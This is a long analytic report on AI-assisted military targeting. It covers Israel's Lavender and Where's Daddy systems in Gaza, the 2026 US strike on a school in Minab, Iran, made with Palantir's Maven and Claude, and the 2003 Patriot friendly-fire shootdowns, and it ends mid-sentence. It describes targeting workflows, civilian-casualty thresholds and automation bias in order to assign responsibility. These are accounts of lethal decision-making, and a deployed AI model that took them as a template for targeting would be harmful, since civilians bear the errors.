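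A person can therefore get a high score for resembling the people on an existing list, even if no one has seen him do anything. War also makes some features less informative, because people who flee their homes change addresses, and many lose phones or share them.

Where's Daddy tracks the phones of people already on a target list and alerts an officer when one of them enters a particular place, often the family home. Human Rights Watch confirmed that the Israeli military uses a tool with this function, but could not confirm any other technical details.

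The accounts differ slightly on which functions belong to which system. The Washington Post's sources described the Gospel as an umbrella system that collected the estimates of many algorithms. Kingsley calls Lavender a database of phone numbers and home addresses, and doesn't mention a score. Some soldiers may use the name Lavender for the scoring software and others for the list.

### From score to strike

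A hypothetical mechanic in Gaza City uses a phone that once belonged to his brother, a Hamas fighter. What happens to him follows the six officers' account of the war's first weeks. Decisions that people made are in italics.

Officers chose the examples from which the Lavender software learned. According to a source who worked with its developers, these included civil defence workers, which made the software more likely to pick out civilians. A mechanic whose phone showed a militant's pattern of calls, and who had moved twice since the bombing began, might have scored 83. Officers also set the score above which a man became a potential target, and they lowered it on days when they ran out of targets.

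About two weeks into the war, the army let officers automatically adopt the lists of suspected militants produced by its Lavender software. Intelligence staff had checked several hundred names by hand and found that the software was right about 90 percent of them. After that, an officer only listened to the target's voice to confirm that he was a man, since the armed groups have no women in their ranks. This check could not reveal that a militant had given his phone to another man. A senior officer whom +972 Magazine calls B. said that most of Lavender's mistakes came from phones that militants had passed on to relatives or other people.

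*An officer then enters the mechanic's name in Where's Daddy.* Fairly junior people could do this. One source said he once added about 1,200 names on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen. At eight in the evening the phone reaches the mechanic's house, and the software sends an alert.

The software then estimated how many other people were in the house by multiplying the number of residents before the war by the share of the neighbourhood's people who seemed to be still there. If ten people used to live in the house and half the neighbourhood seemed to have left, it counted five. *Commanders had already set how many civilian deaths they would accept*. Officers' accounts differ on whether the limit for each low-ranking militant was 15 or 20. *Officers chose the bomb*, usually an unguided one for a junior target, because guided bombs were expensive and scarce. *An officer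 authorised the strike*, and the air force carried it out.

By then the mechanic may have left. Green Social Thought's longer repost of the investigation includes an officer's account of a target who was at home at 8 p.m. The air force bombed the house at 3 a.m., after he had moved elsewhere with his family. Two other families with children were in the building. The army had also stopped checking the results of strikes on junior targets, so officers often didn't know whether they had killed the target.

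According to this account, people made many decisions, but nearly all concerned lists and limits, and only the voice check concerned who the mechanic was.

The estimated number of civilians could be badly wrong even when nobody had misidentified anyone. On 16 November 2023 Israel bombed a house on the edge of Gaza City. The military said it was targeting a tunnel. Sixteen members of the Malaka family had lived in the house before the war. Two surviving brothers told The New York Times that relatives had since moved in, that 52 people were inside that day, and that at least 42 died. If a quarter of the neighbourhood's people had still been there, the formula would have produced an estimate of four people in the house. The formula also depended on working phones, and Gaza's network had failed several hours before the strike.

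### What the numbers mean

Lavender marked as many as 37,000 people. If 10 percent were marked in error, that would be up to 3,700 people. Reviewing the whole list at 20 seconds per person would take about 206 hours. The Washington Post reported that about 300 soldiers were in the targeting centre, so if they split the list evenly, each would have needed only about 41 minutes.

Lavender marked the 37,000 people as potential targets, but nobody has published how many of them the army attacked, so the 3,700 figure is not a count of wrongful deaths. The 37,000 was also a peak. B. said the total changed constantly with the threshold, and when officers lowered it, the software began to include police and civil defence workers. The error rate probably rose at those times, so a single figure of 10 percent cannot hold for every version of the list.

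Even for the names that staff checked, the 10 percent error rate is a rough estimate. If the sample had 400 names, chance alone means the true rate could be between about 7 and 13 percent, or 2,600 to 4,800 of the 37,000 people. The staff were checking for a link to Hamas, which some civilians also have.

The real number of wrongful deaths could be smaller than 3,700 if the army struck only a small part of the list. It could also be much larger, because strikes on men Lavender had correctly identified as militants could also kill their families, and the error rate doesn't include those deaths. The permitted number of civilian deaths per target can't be used to estimate the total either, since 20 for each of 37,000 targets would come to 740,000 people, about a third of Gaza's population.

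The 206-hour figure is even more hypothetical, because it relies on B.'s estimate that he spent 20 seconds on each voice check. The Washington Post's sources said vetting a recommendation from the Gospel or Lavender took between three minutes and five hours. At five hours each, the list would have taken 185,000 hours, which 300 people working 12 hours a day could have finished in about seven weeks.

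The officers also contradict one another about timing. One, E., said the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only the first week or two. Others said the army approved automatic use of the lists about two weeks into the war, and that officers put tens of thousands of names into the tracking systems some weeks after that. If E. is right, the army may have begun using Lavender's lists automatically just as the bombing they were meant to supply with targets ended.

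### The military's reply

The IDF published the full reply it had sent to the Guardian, which had received the officers' accounts from +972 Magazine in advance. The reply addresses most of the investigation's main claims.

| What the officers said | What the IDF replied | What other reporting adds |
|---|---|---|
| Lavender rates how likely people are to be militants | The IDF have no AI system that identifies militants or predicts who is one, only a database that cross-references intelligence | Kingsley also calls it a database; the Washington Post's sources in the NZ Herald describe a score |
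| It marked up to 37,000 people for attack | The database is not a list of confirmed operatives eligible for attack | Three officers told The New York Times that in some units a listing was enough |
| Officers checked only that the target was a man | Directives require analysts to verify each target independently | Practice varied from unit to unit |
| Commanders fixed the permitted civilian deaths in advance | Officers assess each strike individually | An order of 7 October 2023 let officers risk up to 20 civilians in each strike |
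| Unguided bombs destroyed junior militants' family homes | Most munitions were precision-guided, and no policy existed to kill tens of thousands of people at home | US intelligence put the unguided share at about 45 percent, according to CNN |

In places, the IDF describe what their directives require and the officers describe what they did, so both could be telling the truth. The Washington Post's account makes this plausible. Before the war, analysts needed two pieces of intelligence from human sources to confirm a prediction by Lavender. At the start of the war the army reduced that to one, and soldiers in the Gaza division sometimes attacked without any. The military told The New York Times that superiors would have overruled an analyst who relied on Lavender alone.

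The first row of the table is harder to reconcile with the IDF's statement. In February 2023 the head of AI at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, gave a lecture about a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists", which he said the army had first used in 2021. Finding new terrorists goes beyond cross-referencing intelligence in a database. The IDF may mean that software never makes the final identification, but it also denies that the software tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist.

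UPI (2024) found the claimed distinction between the database and a target list unclear, since Israel asserts the right to attack any Hamas target. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) observes that the IDF do not seem to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale.

*The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, by an analyst at the British defence think tank RUSI, acknowledges that nobody can fully judge the claims about these systems without access to them. Human Rights Watch could not document when and where the army used the tools, or how far it combined them with other intelligence. Nobody outside the military can therefore connect a particular death to a particular score. The sample behind the 90 percent figure is not public either.

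Still, the later investigations make it unlikely that the six officers invented the story. The New York Times spoke to more than 25 people who had helped vet, approve or strike targets, and it verified the military orders with officers familiar with them. Lavender's role and the loosened rules are fairly well established, but it is much less clear how many units skipped the checks, and for how long.

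### What the software caused and what commanders chose

In +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel’s AI-powered warfare*, a follow-up article, experts dispute the idea that machines kill at whim. Brian Merchant, a technology reporter, told the magazine that "the problem isn't with the AI" but with what it lets militaries do. RUSI's analyst argues more bluntly that people alone are to blame for any failure of accuracy or discrimination.

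The order of events supports them. The army loosened its strike rules in ways that did not need AI, beginning about two weeks before it reportedly approved Lavender's lists wholesale. A command that took effect at 1 p.m. on 7 October 2023, within hours of the Hamas attack, let officers risk 20 civilians in each strike and let mid-ranking officers strike the lowest-ranking fighters. A further order capped the number of civilians whom strikes could endanger at 500 a day, but commanders removed the cap two days later. They also made warning strikes on roofs optional.

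The bombing slowed after commanders tightened the rules. From 5 November, officers needed special permission to endanger more than ten civilians when targeting a low-ranking militant who posed no imminent threat. Israel dropped nearly 15,000 munitions a month in October and November, but averaged fewer than 2,500 a month from February to May 2024. The army did not have to give up its software to slow the bombing. Shortages of bombs and of undamaged buildings to target must also have contributed to the decline.

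The argument for blaming the software is that the army would have struggled to find so many targets without it. B. said the army did not know who Hamas's junior members were, because it had not routinely tracked them before the war. An order to attack all of them would have been hard to carry out without a way to generate names. The air force also used up much of its carefully researched target bank within days, and the Gospel and Lavender refilled it. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, who studies AI in war, told the Washington Post that a greater tolerance for civilian casualties, combined with faster targeting and questionable accuracy, produced a higher death count than people had previously imagined.

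Software can also affect people's judgment. B. said he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier, and that the machine's coldness "made it easier". Automation bias would strengthen that trust. Senior commanders could not always guard against this bias, because the intelligence reports they received did not show whether a finding came from an algorithm or a human source.

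The IDF told the Washington Post that the tools had, if anything, reduced harm to civilians and made targeting more accurate. Better information could do both, and some analysts may well have used it to do so. Tal Mimran, a former legal adviser to the IDF who favours military AI, thought the tools had transformed the pace of targeting but not its quality.

The Lieber Institute points out that facial recognition, however accurate, can establish who a man is but not whether the law protects him from attack.

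Blaming only the software or only the commanders is too simple, because the campaign needed both.

The commanders' policy created a demand for names, and Lavender supplied them. The officers' accounts show no sign of misalignment, since the software worked as its operators wanted, and they knew about and accepted its errors.

### Reactions to the AI and to the war

Some press coverage in April 2024 was clearly about AI. A commentator for GZERO Media said that, if the story was true, the use of such systems in war had crossed "a dangerous Rubicon". Fortune (2024) said *Terminator*-style autonomous weapons were not the only dystopian possibility. A column in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) asked how Israel chose its targets in a war that had by then killed more than 33,000 Palestinians. The White House said it was looking into the report.

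Ben Saul, an independent expert who serves as the UN special rapporteur on human rights and counterterrorism, argued that overreliance on these systems gave the devastation a veneer of rationality. His larger complaint was that Israel was fighting far outside basic humanitarian rules. South Africa's genocide case against Israel at the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, also raises the question of whether software made crucial targeting decisions, but AI matters there only as part of how Israel fought.

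Technology workers objected to their employers' part in the war. Cheyne Anderson, a Google engineer in the group No Tech for Apartheid, criticised the army's reported use of a Google image tool to identify people in Gaza. She said such systems learn from family photographs and were not designed for life-or-death use on a battlefield. Her criticism was about AI, but her group demanded that Google end its contracts with the Israeli military.

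In 2025, journalists turned to the companies supplying the computing. In August the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call revealed that Unit 8200 was storing vast numbers of intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud service. The London Review of Books describes a wider rush for computing power, during which the army's use of GPT-4 through Azure rose twentyfold. Common Dreams cites a Washington Post report on Google documents showing that in November 2024 an employee requested access to the company's Gemini AI model for the IDF, which wanted to build an assistant for processing documents and audio. These reports do not show that a commercial model selected people to kill.

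On 25 September 2025 Microsoft disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit in Israel's defence ministry. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, announced the decision to employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*. The company had found that the military was using its products to help carry out mass surveillance of Palestinians, according to an Associated Press report in The New Arab, and it was enforcing its terms of service. Its objection would have applied equally to an archive of phone calls that used no AI.

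Human Rights Watch (2025) called the decision an important first step. No Azure for Apartheid, a campaign against Microsoft's Israeli contracts, linked the decision to a sit-in at Smith's office less than a month earlier. TechYes quotes the group as saying that the vast majority of the contract remained intact. By then, a dozen employees had lost their jobs or faced arrest over protests.

The restriction may have had little effect on Unit 8200. The unit appears to have moved the intercepted calls out of Microsoft's Dutch data centre within days of the Guardian's article, well before Microsoft acted. Intelligence sources said it planned to move them to Amazon's cloud, according to a Guardian extract published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. The digital rights group EFF has asked Google and Amazon how they are keeping their human rights promises, but neither has given a substantive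 answer.

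## Did AI cause the strike on the school in Minab?

AI probably did not cause the strike by itself. When American missiles hit an elementary school in southern Iran on 28 February 2026, a US military database still listed the site as a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), and that mistake could have led to the strike without any AI. But the planners were using AI to get through more than 1,000 targets within days, and some reportedly trusted it to catch outdated information, which it did not do. By late November the Pentagon had not published its inquiry, so most of what the public knows about AI's role comes from anonymous officials.

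### The strike and the death toll

On the first day of the war that the United States and Israel launched against Iran, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School in Minab, a city of about 80,000 people near the Strait of Hormuz. According to ABC Color's *Minab sigue de duelo nueve meses después del ataque* (2026), 403 children attended the school. Most of the pupils who died were boys, although early reports often called Shajareh Tayyebeh a girls' school.

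Estimates of the death toll have mostly come down since March. The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026) gave at least 175 dead, and Michigan Public (2026) at least 165. Later in March, OHCHR's *Statement by UN Human Rights Chief Volker Türk* (2026) cited a reported 168, the figure that Iranian state media use. In April, Minab's prosecutor counted 156. According to *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026), the prosecutor listed 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a technician from a nearby clinic and a teacher's unborn child. In September, a UN fact-finding mission reported 157 dead, including 123 children.

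The disagreement seems to be mostly about how many adults died. In November, Iran's Press TV still gave a total of 168 deaths but included the same number of children, 123, according to Sputnik's *Iran Launches Legal Action Against US Over Deadly Minab School Strike* (2026). The UN mission's figure is probably the best available, because it comes from independent investigators and nearly matches the prosecutor's detailed list. Even by the lower counts, no other American targeting error this century has killed as many children.

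The Trump administration has never directly accepted responsibility. On 7 March President Trump said, without giving evidence, that the attack was "done by Iran". The next day the open-source investigation group Bellingcat said it had authenticated a video of a Tomahawk missile striking next to the school, according to ProPublica. No other party to the war appears to have Tomahawks. Within days, officials told reporters that the military's preliminary assessment also put the US at fault. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) reports that in May Admiral Brad Cooper, head of US Central Command (CENTCOM), conceded that the inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile. By July Trump was suggesting that images of the attack might be "AI generated", according to *The Pentagon Under the 'Most Transparent' Administration Is Sitting on Its Report*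 (The UnPopulist, 2026).

### What the Maven Smart System does

CENTCOM's staff used the Maven Smart System to prepare the campaign. Maven is a targeting support system that the data analytics company Palantir built under a $1.3 billion Pentagon contract. According to Military Times, it combines satellite imagery, drone feeds, radar data and intercepted signals in one interface, then classifies targets, recommends weapons and generates strike plans. People still decide what to attack, as they did with Lavender, but Lavender marked people in Gaza, while the mistake in Minab concerned a building.

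Maven also contains Claude, a large language model made by Anthropic, which had a dispute with the Pentagon over safeguards the same year. Accounts of Claude's role differ. According to Military Times, it ranks targets by strategic importance, partly by itself, and drafts a legal justification for each strike. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. Both descriptions may be accurate. If a file labeled a school as a naval base, a model that drafts legal justifications could write a reasonable one for attacking it, because the draft would depend on that label. There is no public evidence that this happened in Minab or that Claude helped select the school.

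American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. The school was already on the list for the first day, so nobody had to choose it in 86 seconds, and the time to check it was before the war. The New Indian Express reports that negotiations with Iran collapsed shortly before the operation, which left only days to assess and approve the targets. If the staff had five days and worked round the clock, they had to clear one target about every seven minutes. Many people worked in parallel, so a single target may have received more time.

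Maven's poor accuracy at identifying objects in images probably has little to do with the Minab strike. The wrong label came from an intelligence database, and nobody has reported that Maven misclassified a recent image of the school as a barracks. Critics often cite Pentagon data from 2024, in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, against 84 percent for human analysts, and less than 30 percent of the time in conditions such as bad weather.

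### How the school stayed on the target list

The fullest account of the failure comes from a Bloomberg investigation in September 2026, which drew on more than two dozen current and former US officials. NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* summarises it at length.

The school stood on land that had once been part of an IRGC naval compound. The site gained separate entrances between mid-2015 and early 2016, according to a Washington Post analysis of satellite imagery in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). A satellite image from 2018 showed painted walls and a football pitch. The school also had a website. The main US intelligence database still listed the site as military. One reason may be that the Defense Intelligence Agency had historically paid less attention to Iran's navy than to Iran's missiles, China or North Korea, as The New York Times reported.

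In 2019 some American analysts noticed the changes but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the database used for targeting. According to a later New York Times report cited by NDTV, the targeting officials used seven-year-old satellite imagery that did not show the school. This is hard to reconcile with the 2018 image, which shows a football pitch. The officials' imagery may have been older than reported, or it may have shown a building that nobody recognised as a school.

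Before the war, planners looked for targets whose destruction would paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond, and IRGC naval sites ranked high. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*, citing the Washington Post, reports that officials had been developing possible targets in Iran for years and added hundreds of locations in the last weeks before the war. It is unclear whether the school was among the late additions. If it was on an older list, Maven may have played no part in making it a possible target.

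The site then went into Maven with the other candidates, still under its old classification, and came out as a recommended target for the first day. Officials said that with Maven, work that had taken hours in earlier conflicts took minutes.

People still had to review the recommendation, including intelligence staff, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders. According to The New Indian Express, confidence in the military classification stayed high throughout. Having more reviewers offers little protection if they all rely on the same record. Suppose each of five reviewers has a 30 percent chance of missing a wrong label. If they check it independently, all five will miss only about one wrong label in 400. If the last four simply trust the first, all five will miss 30 percent of wrong labels.

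Some CENTCOM personnel expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. The officials could not explain why, but this expectation is an example of automation bias. Two people familiar with Palantir's contracts told Bloomberg that staff's understanding of such tools often comes to differ from what the contract specifies. A reviewer who believes the software has already checked a target against everything the military knows has less reason to look for a recent photograph.

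Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had also cut the Pentagon's teams for preventing civilian harm by about 90 percent, to fewer than 20 people, and CENTCOM's own team had shrunk from ten people to one. No civilian-harm specialist reviewed the school before the strike. The rules did not require such a review, and one person could hardly have done it for the whole target list. At ten minutes per target, reviewing 1,000 targets would take about 167 hours, or seven full days.

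The UN mission explained the choice of target somewhat differently. The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* reports the mission's finding that the US relied on intelligence suggesting a senior Iranian commander was at the site, and failed to verify it. The two accounts may describe parts of the same decision, since a tip about a commander would seem more credible at a supposed IRGC base. But if the tip was the main reason for the strike, Maven's recommendation mattered less than the Bloomberg account implies.

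### Would the strike have happened without the software?

In March, former military officials told the news outlet Semafor that "humans — not AI — are to blame". They pointed to old data that people had maintained and then fed into Maven. Ihor Matviyuk, the director of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, made a similar diagnosis in Military Times, although he had no inside knowledge. He thought the missiles had almost definitely flown to coordinates that someone gave them, and blamed the school's closeness to a military site. (He also said that an operator always commands the final strike, which does not fit the test near Chasiv Yar that his own company's chief executive described.)

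Matviyuk was probably right about the coordinates. The school's closeness to the base is a weaker explanation, because the UN mission later found that the school building was the intended point of impact. Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that the mission ruled out a stray missile and collateral damage from an attack on the base next door.

By September, the officials who spoke to Bloomberg described overreliance on AI as one of several causes, along with the outdated intelligence, the rush and the staff cuts. Palantir told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the quality of the data going into Maven or for spotting flaws in the intelligence, and that nothing showed its software had caused the error. According to Hindustan Times, the company built new tools after the strike to re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies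 that human reviewers may have missed. This suggests that Palantir thought software could help with the check that some CENTCOM staff believed they already had, though it is not an admission of fault.

All these people have a stake in the outcome. Palantir sells the software, officials under investigation may prefer to blame a tool or a deadline, and former officers may want to defend a system that their old service depends on. The published facts still allow rough judgments about what would have happened if one thing had been different.

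| If this had been different | Would the strike still have happened? |
|---|---|
| The main database listed the site as a school | Almost certainly not |
| The remarks from 2019 reached the main database | Probably not |
| Planners had no Maven, but the same database and the same target list | Probably, because they would have read the same wrong label |
| Planners had no Maven and could prepare fewer targets | Perhaps not, depending on how high the site ranked |
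| Nobody expected Maven to catch outdated data | Unclear, because staff would also have needed time to check |
| A civilian-harm specialist examined the site | Probably not, if the specialist looked at recent imagery |

The strongest argument that people and data were to blame is that planners without Maven would still have had the same list and started from the same classification. A Tomahawk flies to its coordinates whether a person or a program proposed them. Armed forces can also bomb the wrong building without AI, as in 1999, when American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, an error the US government blamed on outdated maps.

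But without Maven, planners might not have attempted more than 1,000 targets in a few days, because each would still have taken hours of work. A shorter list would have left out the school only if it ranked low, and it was apparently among the sites recommended for the first day. A shorter list would also have left more time per target, which might have been enough for someone to open a current satellite image. This is the best argument that AI contributed to the strike, and it holds even if the software did not malfunction.

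Better software might also have saved the school. A program that searched both intelligence systems might have found the analysts' remarks, which had been there for seven years. The staff seem to have relied on a check that the software did not perform, so blaming AI in general misses part of what went wrong.

None of the accounts shows an AI system deciding on its own to attack. David Petraeus, a retired US Army general, said on 23 October that he believed a person had made the final decision, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). His view fits the other reporting, but it does not settle how much AI mattered, because a person can approve a recommendation that nobody has properly checked.

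### Reactions from March to November

On 12 March more than 120 House Democrats wrote to Hegseth to ask whether the military had used AI, including Maven, to identify the school as a target, and if so, whether a human had verified the target's accuracy. A few days earlier 46 Senate Democrats had sent a similar request for an explanation of the strike. The Pentagon declined to answer publicly, citing its investigation. The New York Times had reported on 11 March that the investigators were examining whether AI models or other data-processing programs were to blame.

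Elsewhere the reaction focused on the dead children and the conduct of the war. The UN Human Rights Council held an urgent debate on 27 March. Türk recorded a statement for it about the "visceral horror" of the bombing. The same month, Amnesty International concluded that American forces had broken the laws of war by failing to take all feasible precautions.

By summer, the argument in Washington had shifted to the Pentagon's unreleased findings. More than 120 days after the strike, the Associated Press (2026) cited an official who said the military had known almost immediately that missiles had struck the site of the school. On 13 July, lawmakers demanded that the Pentagon release its findings (Stewart and Ali, 2026). The next day, Trump told Fox News that he didn't think anybody would ever be able to say what had happened.

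On 17 September the UN fact-finding mission published its conclusion that there were reasonable grounds to believe the US had committed a war crime. The mission found that the missiles had hit the building they were aimed at, and it accused the US of recklessness, which means going ahead despite knowing of a substantial risk that the target was civilian. Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, wrote that the US had intentionally targeted a school building, which can mislead because the mission did not conclude that the planners knew they were attacking a school. The White House dismissed the Human Rights Council's work as "unserious nonsense", and the State Department said it gave the findings no credibility.

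The mission mainly criticized the US for not doing everything feasible to verify the target. An army has that duty whether or not it uses AI to find targets, so this finding doesn't establish what AI contributed to the strike.

Also in September, Representative Thomas Massie, a Republican from Kentucky, introduced a resolution to impeach Hegseth. One of its articles linked the strike to the dismantling of civilian-harm safeguards and the removal of the military's most senior lawyers. The passage that DeCamp quotes criticizes Hegseth's policy of "maximum lethality" and does not mention AI.

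On 8 October more than 70 Democratic lawmakers wrote to Hegseth again. They said they were deeply alarmed by "the continued pattern of civilian casualties" in Iran and by the lack of accountability, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. A week later Bloomberg reported that senior Pentagon officials planned to withhold the report until after the 3 November elections, though officials said it had been nearly complete for months. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand called the delay "disgraceful". The findings were still unpublished on 27 November.

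In November, Iran's vice-president for legal affairs said the country had begun proceedings in the United States and four European countries over the strike. Relatives of the dead are also seeking compensation from the US government in a Tehran court, which held its first hearing in the case that month. Dozens of people a day visit what is left of the school. Ali's father, Zarei, searched morgues and hospitals for four days before he found his son's remains. He told the Spanish news agency EFE he wanted to know how a country with the best technology and satellites had come to attack the school, which is close to the question Congress asked in March.

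### Did any rule on AI targeting change?

The strike had not led to any new law on AI targeting by mid-November. The best-documented policy change promoted military use of AI. In March, while the investigation was ongoing, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg signed a memo that made Maven an official program of record, which gives it a settled place in the Pentagon's plans, and pushed every branch of the armed forces to adopt it by September.

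In June Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defence bill to keep humans in authority over the use of lethal force, according to O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*. The provision does not by itself show that the strike changed anyone's mind, because the growing military use of AI was reason enough to propose it. It probably would not have prevented the strike on the school either, since people approved that attack. Wilbanks and Chappell (2026), in *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI*, argued in July that Congress's proposals on military AI still left important gaps in protecting civilians.

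The House version of the bill would also require the Pentagon to give the final report on Minab to the House Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completing it. The Pentagon still describes the investigation as ongoing, so it could delay the deadline by not declaring the work complete. The Senate's draft contains language meant to force the release of this and other reports on civilian harm. Publishing the Minab report could show what Maven did, but these provisions would not change how the military uses AI to choose targets.

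The House passed its version of the bill on 22 July by 216 votes to 212. The Senate's version contained Kelly's limit on AI. Senate Democrats blocked it the same month in protest over the war with Iran, according to War on the Rocks' *The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight*. On 22 October the Center for American Progress was still urging lawmakers to put robust safeguards into the final text, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*.

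The military can also change its targeting procedures by internal order, so practice may have changed without a new law. CENTCOM held a symposium on reducing civilian harm in October, and Palantir's new checking tools may already affect how officers review targets. In Congress, committee staff were still negotiating a compromise when Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) appeared on 17 November. If lawmakers do not enact the compromise before 3 January 2027, both versions expire, and the Democrats, who won control of the two chambers, will have to start again.

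## How do automated weapons come to hit friendly forces and airliners?

Air defences have to pick out a few enemy missiles among thousands of friendly and civilian flights, often within a minute or so, and they occasionally misidentify a target. In the best-documented accidents, the crew either trusted mistaken software or misread correct data. Armed forces have relied on highly automated air defences since the 1980s and have published at least part of their inquiries into the main accidents. The Pentagon has not yet done so for Minab.

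The software in these accidents followed rules that engineers had programmed, whereas the drones in Ukraine use models trained on images. The accidents are therefore better evidence about how people supervise automated weapons than about modern AI.

### How a radar track becomes a target

A radar measures an object's position repeatedly, and a computer combines the measurements into a track with a speed, course and altitude. The computer then compares the track with stored descriptions of threats. The Patriot, the US Army's air and missile defence system, compares speed, range, altitude and angle of descent, according to *Lessons learned blue blue air defence capabilities*, an article on the Australian Army website The Cove. A fast object descending towards the battery may fit the description of a missile.

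The system also sends a radio challenge called identification friend or foe (IFF). An aircraft with a working transponder and the right code replies automatically. Getting no reply suggests a threat, since a missile can't answer, but it isn't proof, because a friendly jet whose transponder has failed can't answer either.

Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist with more than 35 years' experience of the Patriot, explains in *Patriot Wars* that in semi-automatic mode the system will not fire until an operator authorises the shot. In automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it, so the human is on the loop and has few ways to influence the engagement other than halting it.

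The automatic mode's rules came from Safeguard, a system the United States deployed briefly in the 1970s to intercept nuclear missiles at the edge of space. The Patriot works much lower down, among aircraft of every kind. Early studies that Hawley worked on suggested that the rules were too brittle for those conditions, and the Army at first told units not to use the automatic mode. In the Gulf War of 1991, however, crews switched it on against Iraqi Scud missiles, because intercepting a ballistic missile is too fast and complex for people to control each step. There were anecdotal reports of close calls with friendly aircraft, but by Hawley's account the Army came home very pleased with the Patriot and inclined to trust it. In 1992 he wrote a paper on why crews supervise automation badly, but his arguments for caution had no effect.

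Hawley's main point was that operators struggle to stay attentive. An operator who watches a system work correctly for months gets little practice at taking over, and then has to understand an unfamiliar situation within seconds. After the accidents of 2003, an Army general asked how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley doubts that anyone can reliably do this. He considers an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew to be in effect fully automated, whatever its official mode.

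### The two Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Early on 23 March 2003, just after the invasion of Iraq began, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. (Official documents give the date as 22 March because it was not yet midnight in London.) The crew of an American Patriot battery below was watching for ballistic missiles. Their screen showed the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, heading straight for them. They sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) challenge and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired. The missile killed the pilot and navigator instantly.

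The British board of inquiry found eight contributory factors, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004). The Patriot's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they covered missiles from all over the world, and a Tornado coming in to land met them. The board thought the criteria should have been tailored to the missiles Iraq was known to have. The battery also lacked the codes for Mode 1, the unencrypted IFF signal that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, which may have made the codes harder to obtain and certainly left the crew with a poor picture of the sky. The Tornado's encrypted IFF also had a fault, most likely a power failure that triggered no cockpit warning.

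A reply from the encrypted IFF would have prevented the shot. A short delay probably would have too, because the track would have stopped looking like a missile once the jet's flight path changed. But the Army had taught Patriot crews automation bias by training them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, with little practice at spotting false alarms.

The American investigation put more weight on a fault in the aircraft. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command attributed the misidentification to the jet's failed transponder and found that the crew that fired had followed the existing rules of engagement.

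After the Tornado was shot down, commanders had Patriot units keep their launchers on standby, with the rest of the system in automatic mode, so that there would be a second check before any launch. On 2 April this precaution contributed to the death of Lieutenant Nathan White, a US Navy pilot flying an F/A-18 Hornet back to his carrier from central Iraq. According to Hawley, radar interference had produced a false missile track. The officer directing the batteries told them to bring their launchers to ready, meaning only that they should prepare. But in automatic mode a ready launcher could fire by itself, and the first one did. The interceptor flew towards the false track, activated its own seeker and locked on to White's jet.

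The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) describes a different account, from Central Command's summary. Two batteries each mistook the jet itself for a missile and reported it to a command centre, which made the same mistake. The reports reinforced one another, and the centre ordered two launches. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* cites a third account, from a Center for Naval Analyses report, in which the operator approved the Patriot's recommendation without checking it independently. The accounts disagree about whether anyone meant to fire, but in all of them people acted on a false identification that nobody had properly checked.

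Hawley says an Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer who failed to stop the engagement. Central Command said in December 2004 that it planned no punishment. White's father, who had flown combat missions in Vietnam, said he did not hold the young soldiers responsible.

The shootdowns changed how forces use the Patriot. The Air Force, which has operational control over Patriot units, took away their authority to fire, even in self-defence, and they launched no more missiles in that war. Under a later Army manual cited by Brookings, crews may engage aircraft, helicopters and cruise missiles only in manual mode, but they may engage ballistic and anti-radiation missiles automatically, and typically do. The manual-mode rule therefore offers little protection when the Patriot mistakes an aircraft for an anti-radiation missile, as it did with the Tornado.

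Training improved less. In a briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army acknowledged that officers' other skills had decayed because of a 12-year focus on ballistic missiles. Crews now learn to question the system's identifications, but Hawley wrote in 2017 that their training was not much longer than before and that similar mistakes still occurred in tests of new Patriot software. The British inquiry led to recommendations that aircrews check their IFF after take-off and that every kind of IFF failure trigger a cockpit warning.

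After the war, a technical specialist on the Army's investigating team read the 1992 paper and told Hawley that it had predicted everything that happened to the Patriot in Iraq. The research and the earlier close calls had been good evidence of a danger, but they had alarmed almost nobody who could act on it.

### Why a very accurate system still hits friends

A system that rarely makes mistakes will still shoot at friendly aircraft if it tracks enough of them. The expected number of wrongful engagements is:

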